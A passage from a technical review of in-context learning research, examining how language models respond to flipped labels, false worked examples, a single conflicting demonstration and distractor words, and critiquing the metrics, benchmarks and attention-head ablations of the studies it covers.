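These are old models, and the boundary that Wei and colleagues drew between small and large has not held. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, already chose permuted labels more often when given more demonstrations. In the flipping tests of *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all the models learned the flipped labels, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. One of these, Mamba2, is a state space model, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. So although attention heads may produce label-following in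 transformers, a network can evidently follow labels without them.

Flipped labels still seem harder for models to follow than ordinary ones. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels. A model that treated label words as symbols with no meaning of their own would perform equally well with either.

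### Eight inverted examples in small models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models can't flip their labels at all. The study covers eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, eight classification datasets and up to eight demonstrations. Its main measure, the semantic override rate, is exactly zero in every condition. The measure is:

override rate = share of answers that equal the true label and also equal the inverted label

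Inverting a label always changes it, so no answer can satisfy both conditions. Even a model that flipped every label perfectly would score zero, so the result follows from the definition and is not evidence about the models.

The table shows accuracy figures from the same study on SST-2, the film-review dataset, as the percentage of predictions that match the true labels.

| Model | 1 inverted example | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 correct examples |
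|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 90.7 |

When a task has only two labels, every wrong answer matches the inverted label. By this measure, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the inversion 63 per cent of the time after eight inverted examples, while the instruction-tuned version split its answers almost evenly between the true and inverted labels. On the hate-speech dataset Ethos, three models, including one with only 1 billion parameters, followed the inversion about 64 per cent of the time.

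This reconciles the claim that small models fail to adopt inverted labels with the large drop in their accuracy. Most of them end up between the two meanings. Krishna Kumar is right that an even mixture isn't a coherent new classifier, but accuracy was still falling at eight examples in every row of the table, so the study can't show that the models would never adopt the inverted labels given more examples. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which favored the ordinary meaning.

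Some of the lost accuracy is confusion. On AG News, which has four topics, the instruction-tuned Llama model got 43.9 per cent right with inverted labels, down from 85.6 per cent with correct ones. Only 20.8 per cent of its answers matched the inverted label, and the other 35.3 per cent went to the two remaining topics. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong topics, 18.7 per cent of its answers would have matched the inverted label, so the model showed little sign of having learned the inverted labelling.

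Eight examples may simply be too few. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe in-context learning as accumulating evidence for one reading of the prompt over another. For flipped labels, their formula amounts to:

log odds of the flipped meaning = log prior odds + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The prior odds describe how strongly the model favours the ordinary meaning before any examples. When α is above zero, each new example adds less evidence than the one before.

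Suppose, using invented values, that the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the flipped meaning, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. After 8 examples, the probability of the flipped meaning is still only about 2 per cent, so someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model was unaffected by false examples. The probability reaches 50 per cent at 48 examples and 99 per cent at 128.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the account on sentences of financial news with permuted sentiment labels. The models switched to the permuted labels, but needed substantially more examples to do so than they had needed to adopt a personality trait in the main experiments. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the models' behaviour on held-out data.

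A good fit doesn't show that the model infers a rule, though. Softmax turns any steadily growing difference in logits into an S-shaped probability curve. If each extra false label made copying heads add a little to the wrong answer's logit, the curve could look much the same.

### The labels "A" and "B"

Halawi and colleagues used film reviews labeled "A" and "B" to argue that the model was not merely relabelling. They reasoned that if a model treated "Positive" and "Negative" as arbitrary names, its provisional answers should develop through the layers just as they do with labels unrelated to the task.

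With incorrect demonstrations, accuracy fell in the late layers for both pairs of labels, but early exits beat chance only when the labels were real words. The ordinary meaning of "Positive" evidently affects what the middle layers compute, so the model doesn't treat the word as an arbitrary symbol at every layer.

The model might still compute the ordinary label first and then, in later layers, swap it according to the examples. With real words as labels, the logit lens would show the right answer in the middle layers and the swapped one at the end, a pattern called overthinking. With "A" and "B" as labels, the model could classify a review as hostile equally early, but neither letter ordinarily means hostile, so the lens's accuracy would be no better than chance until the model had used the examples to link hostility to a letter.

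So the test rules out one version of the new-task account, but late layers could still be applying a learned swap to an answer formed in earlier layers. The test also covers only one dataset. Calling demonstrations with arbitrary labels "incorrect" is also odd, since neither "A" nor "B" is the true label for a good film. In that condition, the late fall in accuracy only shows that the model has learned the assignment in the prompt rather than the opposite one, which the experimenters scored as correct.

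### Heads that carry "add one"

Ye and colleagues found a two-step process of this kind in arithmetic. One of their prompts continues the right-hand column of this table:

| Sum | Ordinary answer | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4+3 | 7 | 8 |
| 3+2 | 5 | 6 |
| 6+0 | 6 | 7 |
| 3+3 | 6 | 7 |
| 1+0 | 1 | to be completed |

The answer that fits the pattern is 2, which the model can't copy because it appears nowhere among the earlier answers. Ye and colleagues excluded from their main evaluation every test case whose answer had already appeared. All six models they tested learned the task to some degree, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

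To find the heads responsible in Gemma-2 9B, they patched activations from ordinary sums into off-by-one sums, a single pathway at a time. This led to a circuit with three groups of heads:

- Previous-token heads act at each answer in the examples and attend to the equals sign before it. On the researchers' account, the model has already drafted the ordinary sum there, and these heads record that the printed answer differs from the draft.
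- Function induction heads act at the last equals sign. They attend to the earlier answers, collect the recorded difference and write it into the current position. There are six of them, in layers 25 to 39 of a 42-layer model.
- Consolidation heads, in the last two layers, appear to combine the results.

The layout closely resembles the induction circuit, but the later heads fetch a change to make to an answer, rather than a token as an induction head would. The six function induction heads are the ones that, when replaced, returned the model to ordinary addition.

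No single head adds one, and the rule comes only from the heads' combined output. On prompts that only repeat a digit, one head mostly promoted the next digit, another suppressed the digit just below the repeated one, and another promoted all the larger digits. At least in Llama-2 7B, none of these heads are function vector heads.

The same six heads also help with tasks that people wouldn't consider errors. Ye and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs while Gemma-2 was adding two to sums, shifting multiple-choice answers by one letter, encoding letters in a Caesar cipher and adding in base 8. Accuracy dropped substantially on all four tasks. Some accuracy remained on the cipher and multiple-choice tasks, so other components also contribute to those two.

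The learned rule can be rough, as in base-8 addition. 25+16 is 43 in base 8 and 41 in base 10, but 60+16 is 76 in both. The model seems to treat the task as ordinary addition with an occasional correction. It failed to correct the ordinary sum in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and changed the sum unnecessarily in 7 per cent of the others. When the six heads' outputs were replaced, it never made a correction.

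Removing heads like these to make a model more truthful would therefore take away a useful ability, and Ye and colleagues extend this warning to false induction heads. The earlier ablation, which narrowed GPT-J's accuracy gap by 38.9 per cent, doesn't show whether they are right. It reduced accuracy only slightly under correct labels, but a model never has to depart from a word's ordinary meaning when the labels are correct, so it could have lost that ability and still scored well.

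It is also unclear whether the GPT-J heads carry a rule at all. Ye and colleagues describe permuted labels as another two-step task, in which the model classifies the text and then permutes the answer. They regard the second step as a conditional form of copying. The heads' own outputs strongly favour the false label, as expected if they write the label directly. But a head that carried a rule for swapping labels could look similar on this measure.

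Moving a head's output from one query to another could distinguish copying from learning a new rule. Researchers would record the head's output for "beet" in a prompt whose demonstrations swap "vegetable" and "sport", then insert it while the model labels "hockey" with no demonstrations. The inserted output would push the answer further towards "sport" if it carries a copied label, but towards "vegetable" if it carries the swap.

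The same model may both copy and learn a new rule. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B did better on off-by-one addition when the correct answer had already appeared among the examples, which suggests that they also copied when they could. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit doesn't account for all the behaviour.

### False theories about the real world

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark of pseudoscience questions that tests whether a model can recognise that a rule it has learned from examples doesn't apply. It has 700 false theories, 100 in each of seven fields from physics to history, with five test items per theory. About 200 come from real pseudoscience on the internet, and the researchers wrote the rest in the same style.

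In one item, the user presents a personal system of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. Three worked examples apply the formula. In the first, a 2 kg object speeds up from 10 to 15 metres per second in 5 seconds, and the stated answer is 6. The real force is 2 newtons, because only the change in velocity counts. The user then asks about a 4 kg object that goes from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false formula gives 24 newtons, while real physics gives 8.

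The benchmark's main score is the Reality Rate, the share of replies that give the real answer out of all replies that give either the real answer or the false rule's answer. The table gives all figures as percentages.

| Model | Real answer | False rule's answer | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6 | 40.4 | 55.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3 | 49.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
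| GLM-5.3 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4 | 56.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9 | 81.9 | 13.6 |

Several of these developers have since released newer models. The automatic scoring may also be slightly harsh. People checked 100 difficult replies that mentioned both answers. The scorer matched their judgments on all 43 replies that settled on the false rule, but on only 47 of the 54 that settled on the real answer.

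A bigger problem is that the prompts may not make clear which answer the user wants. By design, they never state that the rule is false or ask the model to ignore it, so the model has only hints. In the mechanics item, the hints conflict. The user asks for the "actual average net force" on a real object, which points to 8. But the user has already defined the theory's force as that same quantity, and the examples apply that definition, which points to 24. A careful person could give either answer, but would more likely point out the mistake and give both.

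The ambiguity is worse for base models, which are trained to continue text, not to act as assistants. After three worked examples that use one formula, the natural continuation is a fourth that uses it too. The benchmark has no version in which models are explicitly told to give the textbook answer, so we can't tell how many of the "false" answers would disappear if the request were clear. Low scores are good evidence that models go along with a confident false theory, but weaker evidence that they can't tell it is false.

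The decline with size in the Qwen3 base models is also unclear, because the Reality Rate stayed between 27.5 and 27.7 per cent at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and dropped only at 14 billion.

Removing both the worked examples and the stated theory raised the Reality Rate by 44 points on average. This is more than the sum of the two separate effects, so when only one is removed, the other seems to partly make up for it. Removing the examples had a larger effect than removing the theory, but this doesn't show that the model was wrong to follow the examples, since they were also the best evidence that the user wanted the theory applied.

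The late MLP neurons that Li and colleagues identified explain little of the effect. They account for a shift of 0.07 logits, which changes the odds between the two answers by only about 7 per cent. The shift is probably real, because the team measured it on 209 theories that it had not used to choose the neurons, and random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

Training has a much larger effect, and can raise or lower the Reality Rate. Symbol tuning, which trains a model on examples with arbitrary labels, improved the 14-billion-parameter model's ordinary in-context learning but cut its Reality Rate from 24.1 to 8.3 per cent. Li and colleagues' method trains on a mix of examples whose rule applies to the question and examples whose rule doesn't, with each prompt worded to indicate whether the rule applies. It raised the same model's Reality Rate to 36.9 per cent and improved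 ordinary in-context learning more than symbol tuning did. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no such gain in Reality Rate.

To test whether the trained models had merely learned to distrust anything described as a private theory, the researchers gave the trained 8-billion-parameter model prompts that explicitly applied the rule to the question. Each prompt had two versions, one calling the rule private and the other official. The model gave the same answer to both versions about 97 per cent of the time.

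## One wrong example among several right ones

False labels and false theories contradict what the model already knows. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied a conflict within the prompt, where most of the examples follow one rule and a single example follows another. Without any examples, the model could do little more than guess.

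### Two tasks that depend on the examples

In the first task, operator induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. The model has to work out which one from solved examples and apply it to new numbers. This invented prompt has three additions and one multiplication:

| Line of the prompt | Rule it follows |
|---|---|
| 8 ? 6 = 14 | addition |
| 3 ? 5 = 8 | addition |
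| 9 ? 4 = 36 | multiplication |
| 6 ? 7 = 13 | addition |
| 7 ? 5 = | to be completed |

Addition gives 12, multiplication gives 35, and subtraction, which no example supports, gives 2. The instructions name the three operations, so the model only has to choose among operations it can already perform.

In the second task, fake word inference, the examples translate invented phrases, as in "zandolex vundelka means purple sheep". Three examples pair "zandolex" with purple and one pairs it with blue. The model then has to give the colour of a new "zandolex" phrase.

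Jiao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two instruction-tuned Llama models. The table shows their accuracy in per cent with no examples and with four correct ones.

| Model | Operator, none | Operator, four | Fake words, none | Fake words, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35 | 84 | 3 | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 99 | 3 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 | 83 | 7 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 90 | 8 | 93 |

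Choosing an operation at random would score about 33 per cent, so the models did need the examples.

### The cost of a single corruption

The researchers corrupted one position at a time and compared each prompt with its uncorrupted version. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average across all cases, and by as much as 58 points in the operator task. The losses persisted with eight examples, seven of them correct.

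The errors mostly followed the corrupted rule. When a model got an operator question right before the corruption and wrong after it, the wrong answer matched the corrupted operator 81 per cent of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. Both figures are well above the 50 per cent expected from picking one of the two wrong operators at random.

Corrupting an example also removes a correct one, which could lower accuracy by itself. This loss is unlikely to explain much here, because three of the four models did about equally well on the operator task with four, six or eight correct examples. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, separated the two effects in Jev, a commercial text classifier. Deleting correct examples lowered the score by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them did.

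A further control would replace the example with a different correct one, because *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing an example's input can lower accuracy even when the example stays correct. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) ran this control on a task where models label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". In one test on the base version of Qwen3-4B, with six examples in the prompt, one example's sentence was replaced with a sentence of the other class, which made its label wrong. This lowered the margin of the right answer by 2.87 nats, enough to divide its odds by about 18. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

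A lone example can also strongly influence the model when it is right. In one of Liu's tests, Qwen3-8B labelled 42 per cent of queries correctly when one of the eight examples had the label the queries needed, and none when all eight had the other label.

Jiao and colleagues' prompts don't warn the model that an example may be wrong, but those in *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) do. That study asked models to write the rule behind ten examples as a short program. With one wrong example, GPT-4o's accuracy on a Caesar cipher rose from 68 to 75 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 50 to 24. The warning evidently doesn't always prevent the harm, but the wrong cipher examples contained random letters, so they offered no second rule to follow. A test of addition in base 8 is closer to Jiao and colleagues' design, because the wrong example was an ordinary base-10 sum.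 With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 22 to 8 per cent in base 8 but rose from 3 to 8 per cent in base 9.

### Both rules in the middle layers

To see how the conflict develops inside the models, Jiao and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the residual stream at one layer, to detect whether any example in the prompt used a given operator. When one example was corrupted, the probes detected both operators, and the signal emerged mainly between layers 5 and 20.

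The logit lens showed almost no probability for either operator until the late layers. In the researchers' most detailed results, the last layer gave the correct operator a probability of 0.53 and the other operator zero when all the examples agreed. With one corrupted example, those probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22.

From this they propose a two-phase account. In the first phase, conflict creation, components in the early and middle layers take in both the correct and the corrupted evidence. In the second, conflict resolution, late layers select an answer and sometimes give the minority rule too much weight.

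The probes are weak evidence for the first phase. In a quarter of their positive training prompts, only one of the four examples used the target operator, so the probes learned to detect a single such example, which is exactly what a corruption adds. They show that the model represents the presence of multiplication somewhere in the prompt, but not that it represents multiplication as a possible meaning of the question mark.

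The lens results are more informative, because both operators gain probability as answers. The corrupted operator received more than a third of their combined probability, whereas it would have received a quarter if the model had divided probability in proportion to the examples.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave large models prompts that mixed examples of three or four tasks in equal numbers. The models typically gave noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. A small model that the researchers had trained on one task at a time divided its probability roughly in proportion to the mix of examples. This suggests that giving weight to two rules isn't a fault in itself, and that the failure in Jiao and colleagues' tests lies in how much weight the minority rule gets.

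The timing of the second phase is also less certain than the lens results suggest. For the probes and the lens, the researchers changed the question so that the model would name the operator immediately. In the accuracy tests, the models reasoned step by step for up to 2,048 tokens, with Qwen3's thinking mode switched on. A model could choose an operator at any point in that reasoning, so the late layers at a single position may have little effect on the choice.

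### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues then looked for attention heads behind each phase. Vulnerability heads, their candidates for the first, attend strongly to an example and change their output a lot when that example is corrupted:

vulnerability = attention to the example × relative change in the head's output

The attention is measured from the position just before the answer and averaged over the example's tokens. The relative change is the size of the difference between the head's corrupted and clean outputs, divided by the size of the clean output. A hypothetical head with an attention of 0.04 and a relative change of 0.5 would score 0.02. High scores were concentrated in early and middle layers.

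Susceptible heads, the candidates for the second phase, lose much of their support for the correct rule when one example is corrupted:

susceptibility = preference with all examples correct − preference with one corrupted

A head's preference is the amount it adds directly to the correct rule's logit, minus the amount it adds directly to the corrupted rule's logit. The head's score is the drop in this preference, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.7. The highest scores were in late layers, where false induction heads are also found, but the score doesn't depend on where a head attends.

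A high score on either measure doesn't show that a head is malfunctioning. Any head that carries evidence from an example should change its output when the example changes. Even a head that counted the examples perfectly would reduce its preference when the count went from 4–0 to 3–1. The evidence against these heads therefore comes from how the model behaves without them.

### Masking the heads

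The researchers masked 5, 8 or 10 heads of each type and measured accuracy on corrupted operator prompts. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in per cent, for 5, 8 and 10 masked heads in that order.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6, 4.9, 8.5 | 10.3, 8.4, 8.2 | −0.9, −2.3, −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9, 0.9, 1.6 | 1.6, 1.9, 1.9 | −0.4, −2.1, −4.2 |
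| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0, 11.1, 8.2 | 0.9, 4.3, 1.3 | −0.7, −2.2, −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9, 4.6, 2.0 | 1.3, 2.0, 1.4 | −0.9, −2.6, −4.9 |

These are relative gains, so an improvement of 10 per cent would raise an accuracy of 60 per cent to 66. The average gain is just under 4 per cent, and only two of the 24 results are over 10 per cent, the figure Jiao and colleagues emphasise. In the two larger models, many of the gains are about the size of their margins of error. The contrast with random heads is more convincing, because masking random heads lowered accuracy in every case.

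The researchers don't report what the masking does when all the examples are correct. Three of the models made errors on those prompts too, so masking might help them with the task in general. The researchers also don't report whether the masked models followed the corrupted operator less often, which would be more direct evidence about the conflict.

Other tests give modest support to the account. In Qwen3-4B, masking vulnerability heads reduced the susceptibility of the top late heads more than masking random heads did, which links the two phases. The corruption also made the model less certain of each next word as it reasoned. Masking five susceptible heads reversed about a fifth of that change, and masking five vulnerability heads reversed about 6 per cent.

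Small gains would make sense if many heads contribute to the effect. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, removing any single head from the base version of Qwen3-4B changed the margin by at most 0.14 nats. Removing the 20 heads that contributed most to reading the labels lowered it by 0.74 nats.

### The position of the wrong example

The loss of accuracy from a corrupted example varied with its position in the list, although position should not matter because the examples are independent and interchangeable. Masking vulnerability heads reduced the variance between positions by 12 to 23 per cent, but the researchers report no comparison with masking random heads.

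Earlier research found that late examples tend to count for more. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), GPT-3 called nearly 90 per cent of reviews negative after a prompt in which three quarters of the examples were positive but the last was negative. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes this recency bias to the way position affects attention scores, in both early and late layers. (Jiao and colleagues also cite Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, but that study moved the whole block of examples within the prompt, which is a different effect.)

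When Gao and Gao shuffled the order of the examples, the average margin stayed the same, but the margin on half of the prompts changed by more than a nat. The heads that read the labels favoured late examples, while about two dozen others pushed against the most recent label and roughly cancelled this bias.

The wrong example's influence varies with its position in the list, so the models probably don't simply count how many examples support each rule. That influence depends partly on how much attention the position receives.

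### Copying or applying the wrong rule

In the operator task, the misled model can't be copying an answer, because for 7 ? 5 in the prompt above it would answer 35, which appears nowhere in the examples. To do so, it has to infer that 9 and 4 give 36 by multiplication and then multiply 7 and 5. This is closer to function induction, where Ye and colleagues found heads that carry a change to apply to an answer.

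The model might still be copying in a looser sense, by reusing the operation from whichever example attracts the most attention, without comparing the examples. That would explain the position effects. It would also resemble copying by similarity, except that the model would reuse an operation instead of a word.

The fake word task doesn't rule out ordinary copying. "Purple" and "blue" both appear in the prompt after "zandolex", so heads that attend to earlier colour words and copy them could produce either answer. Yet the two tasks seem to share some late heads. In Qwen3-4B, they shared 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads and 4 of the 20 vulnerability heads, whereas two random sets of 20 would usually have none in common. Masking the ten most susceptible heads from the fake word task also improved accuracy on corrupted operator prompts by an average of 3.8 per cent. The susceptible heads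 therefore probably do more than copy colour words, though they may just help produce many kinds of answers.

In both tasks, the model overrides most of the evidence, not the meaning of a word, since "?" and "zandolex" have no relevant meaning until the examples give them one.

As with false induction heads, we could test whether the susceptible heads carry a rule by moving their outputs from a prompt full of multiplications into a prompt full of additions and checking whether the model multiplies. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did something similar on other tasks in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They replaced a small part of a model's activations with the matching part from another task, which pushed the model's predictions towards that task's relation. Random swaps of the same size had little effect.

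## Why models repeat distractor words from the prompt

Irrelevant text can mislead a model even when it doesn't have the form of the task, as a wrong worked example does. When Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to grade-school maths problems in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, the models of the time solved far fewer of them. An invented example is "Ana picks 14 apples and gives away 5. Her brother is 9. How many apples does she have left?" Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did taking the most common answer from several attempts.

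Irrelevant sentences barely affect some newer models. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added such sentences to 100 problems of this kind. OpenAI's o4-mini had an accuracy of 98.0 per cent on the original problems and scored 96.6 on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. GPT-4o mini fell from 89.3 to 68.3. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested extra steps in the reasoning instead, and the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by at most one point.

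Distractors still lower scores on harder material. In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), an irrelevant document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition maths from 87.7 to 81.3. On questions that require combining several documents, a distractor written to resemble the question lowered the model's score from 84 to 33. *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of 14 to 20 points for reasoning models on maths problems in Bangla. None of these tests covers the newest models of late 2026.

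### Contextual entrainment in four kinds of prompt

A lower score on a maths problem doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. Niu and colleagues studied a much smaller case, in which the model has to predict one word and the context contains a competing one. Contextual entrainment is the change in the competing word's logit:

entrainment = logit with the context − logit without it

They used four kinds of context. In the examples below, the question is always "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and the right answer is "orange".

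| Context | Text before the question | Word that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random token | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The team built prompts like these from 15 kinds of fact, such as capitals, currencies and the makers of products, and tested GPT2-XL and four Llama models. The pattern appeared in all five, although later studies find that its strength depends on model size. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after adding the context:

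| Context | Distractor's logit | Right answer's logit | Distractor's probability | Right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random token | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

A random token became about ten times as likely in this model and about 100 times as likely in its instruction-tuned version, but it started near zero and its probability stayed well under 1 per cent. Related distractors became only about six times as likely, but they ended up much more likely than the random token because words like "white" were already plausible answers. The distractors with the largest relative increase are therefore not the ones most likely to cause a wrong answer.

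Counterfactual statements had the strongest effect. "Bananas are green" raised the model's score for "green" by more than the true sentence raised its score for "white". The false sentence doesn't contradict the question, because it is about bananas and the question is about mangoes. Niu and colleagues don't establish why false statements have more influence.

The table also shows that a related distractor made the right answer more likely on average. Niu and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, its top answers became "Spanish", "Spain" and the beginning of "Castilian".

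Their more detailed figures complicate this explanation. For questions about a country's language, a related sentence raised the right answer's average probability from 23 to 56 per cent, but an irrelevant sentence raised it just as much. A random token lowered it to 18 per cent. Perhaps any plain factual sentence makes a factual completion more likely than a poetic one. For currencies, the related sentence does seem to have provided a hint, since it raised the probability from 19 to 51 per cent, compared with 18 per cent after an irrelevant sentence.

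### Entrainment without a repeated prefix

When "Promotion" is the only word before the mango question, an induction head has no earlier match to copy from, so the random-token prompts are the clearest evidence that entrainment is separate from induction.

The related prompts are much less clear. In the mango example, "are" comes just before "white" and is also the last word of the question, so an ordinary induction head could promote "white".

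The same problem is more obvious in Zheng and Shi's prompt about Japan and China, where the second sentence repeats nearly all the words that led up to "Tokyo". Of 2,280 test prompts in this style, 1,722 met Zheng and Shi's criteria for measurable distraction. In those prompts, the right answer's lead over the distractor shrank by an average of 3.86 logits. They call the whole effect contextual entrainment, a broader use of the term than the random-token result supports.

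### A search with a switch on every head

Niu and colleagues next looked for the attention heads responsible. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, far too many to try every combination, and testing them singly could miss heads that do the same job. They trained a set of switches instead, leaving the model's own weights unchanged:

1. Each head gets a switch that can set its output to zero.
2. Each switch has one learnable number, l. The sigmoid function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, which acts as the probability that the head is off.
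3. At every training step, the program adds random noise to l and rounds the result to "on" or "off". Rounding gives no useful gradient, so the program computes the gradient as though the switch could take any value in between.
4. Training then adjusts all 1,024 numbers to lower this loss:

loss = (distractor's logit − right answer's logit) + λ × average of σ(l) over all heads

The bracket falls as the right answer pulls ahead. The other part is the sparsity term, which makes it costly to switch off many heads. (In the formula as Niu and colleagues print it, a value of 1 means that a head stays on, which would reverse the sparsity term. Zheng and Shi define 1 as "removed" in their version of the search, which gives the intended direction.)

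The researchers set λ to 1, so switching off every head would add only 1 to the loss. Removing one more head lowers the loss if it widens the right answer's lead by as little as a thousandth of a logit. They used a larger penalty of 0.1 per head when choosing which stage of training to keep. But neither penalty makes the search stop once the model answers as it would without the distractor.

For each kind of fact, the researchers trained the switches on 80 per cent of the data, chose the final set using another 10 per cent, and reported results on the remaining 10 per cent. The held-out test guards against switches that work only on particular prompts. It may be a weak test of whether the heads generalise to new countries, because the capitals data contains only 24 facts. If the researchers split the data by pairs of facts, the same countries could appear in both training and test prompts.

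### Thirty-six heads for capital cities

For capitals, the search chose 36 heads, or 3.5 per cent of the total. The table gives averages on the test prompts.

| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, distractor | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
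| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's average rank | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

Entrainment almost disappeared in the altered model. Adding the context raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 in the intact model and by 0.14 in the altered one. The distractor's rank returned most of the way to its level without context.

The distractor had lowered the margin from 10.76 to 7.69, but ablating the heads raised it to 13.20, which is 2.44 above the level with no distractor. If the heads had only been passing on the distractor's effect, removing them should have brought the margin back to about 10.76.

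The extra 2.44 logits have two sources. Switching off the heads increased the margin by 0.86 even without any context, because other capitals lost some support, so the heads had some effect even when there was no distractor to copy. The other 1.58 came from adding the context with the heads off. A sentence about another capital helps the model answer, and with the heads off it still helps but barely promotes the wrong city. This part of the overshoot is compatible with the original claim, since the fair comparison is a prompt that gives the useful hint without boosting the distractor.

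One example suggests that the heads do more than promote words from the prompt. The context was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. The intact model ranked "Abu", the start of "Abuja", first, "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth. Berlin appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model must have recalled it from the mention of Germany. Switching off the 36 heads pushed "Moscow" down to 68th place, but it also pushed "Berlin" down to 53rd, which copying words from the prompt can't explain.

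Niu and colleagues don't report how removing the heads changes results on random-token prompts, where entrainment is easiest to separate from other kinds of copying. The search for these heads used sentences about the same kind of fact as the question, so it could also have picked up induction heads and heads that match similar sentences. The label "entrainment heads" therefore covers every head the search found, and some of them may have little to do with the boost to a lone random word.

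The set of heads isn't unique either. When the researchers repeated the search five times for capitals, it selected 60 to 96 heads each time. For any two runs, 32 to 55 per cent of the heads selected by at least one run were selected by both. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by only 3 to 5 per cent, so the search finds something consistent, but many different sets evidently work. Niu and colleagues suggest that some heads may act as backups for others.

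### Larger overshoots in other relations

The search also worked for the other 14 kinds of fact, selecting 30 to 110 heads for each. The selected heads differed from one kind of fact to another, but the conclusions of later studies differ from those of Niu and colleagues about how specific each set is to its kind of fact. Four examples show how much the margins changed. The no-context figures are averages over all facts of that kind, while the others come only from the test prompts, so small differences between the two mean little.

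| Kind of fact | Heads off | Margin, no context | Margin, distractor | Margin, distractor and heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 30 | 6.50 | 6.20 | 8.95 |
| Landmark's country | 59 | 8.95 | 3.93 | 9.68 |
| Product's maker | 110 | 9.16 | 3.62 | 16.47 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 56 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 11.16 |

In all 15 cases, the final margin was above the average without context, and the fruit result is the most extreme. Without a distractor, the model only modestly prefers the right colour to a wrong one, presumably because many colours are plausible. The final margin is more than four times as large, which removing a distraction can't explain. The related context didn't help either, since it slightly lowered the right colour's logit. The search seems to have found heads that support rival colours in general, which is what its loss rewards.

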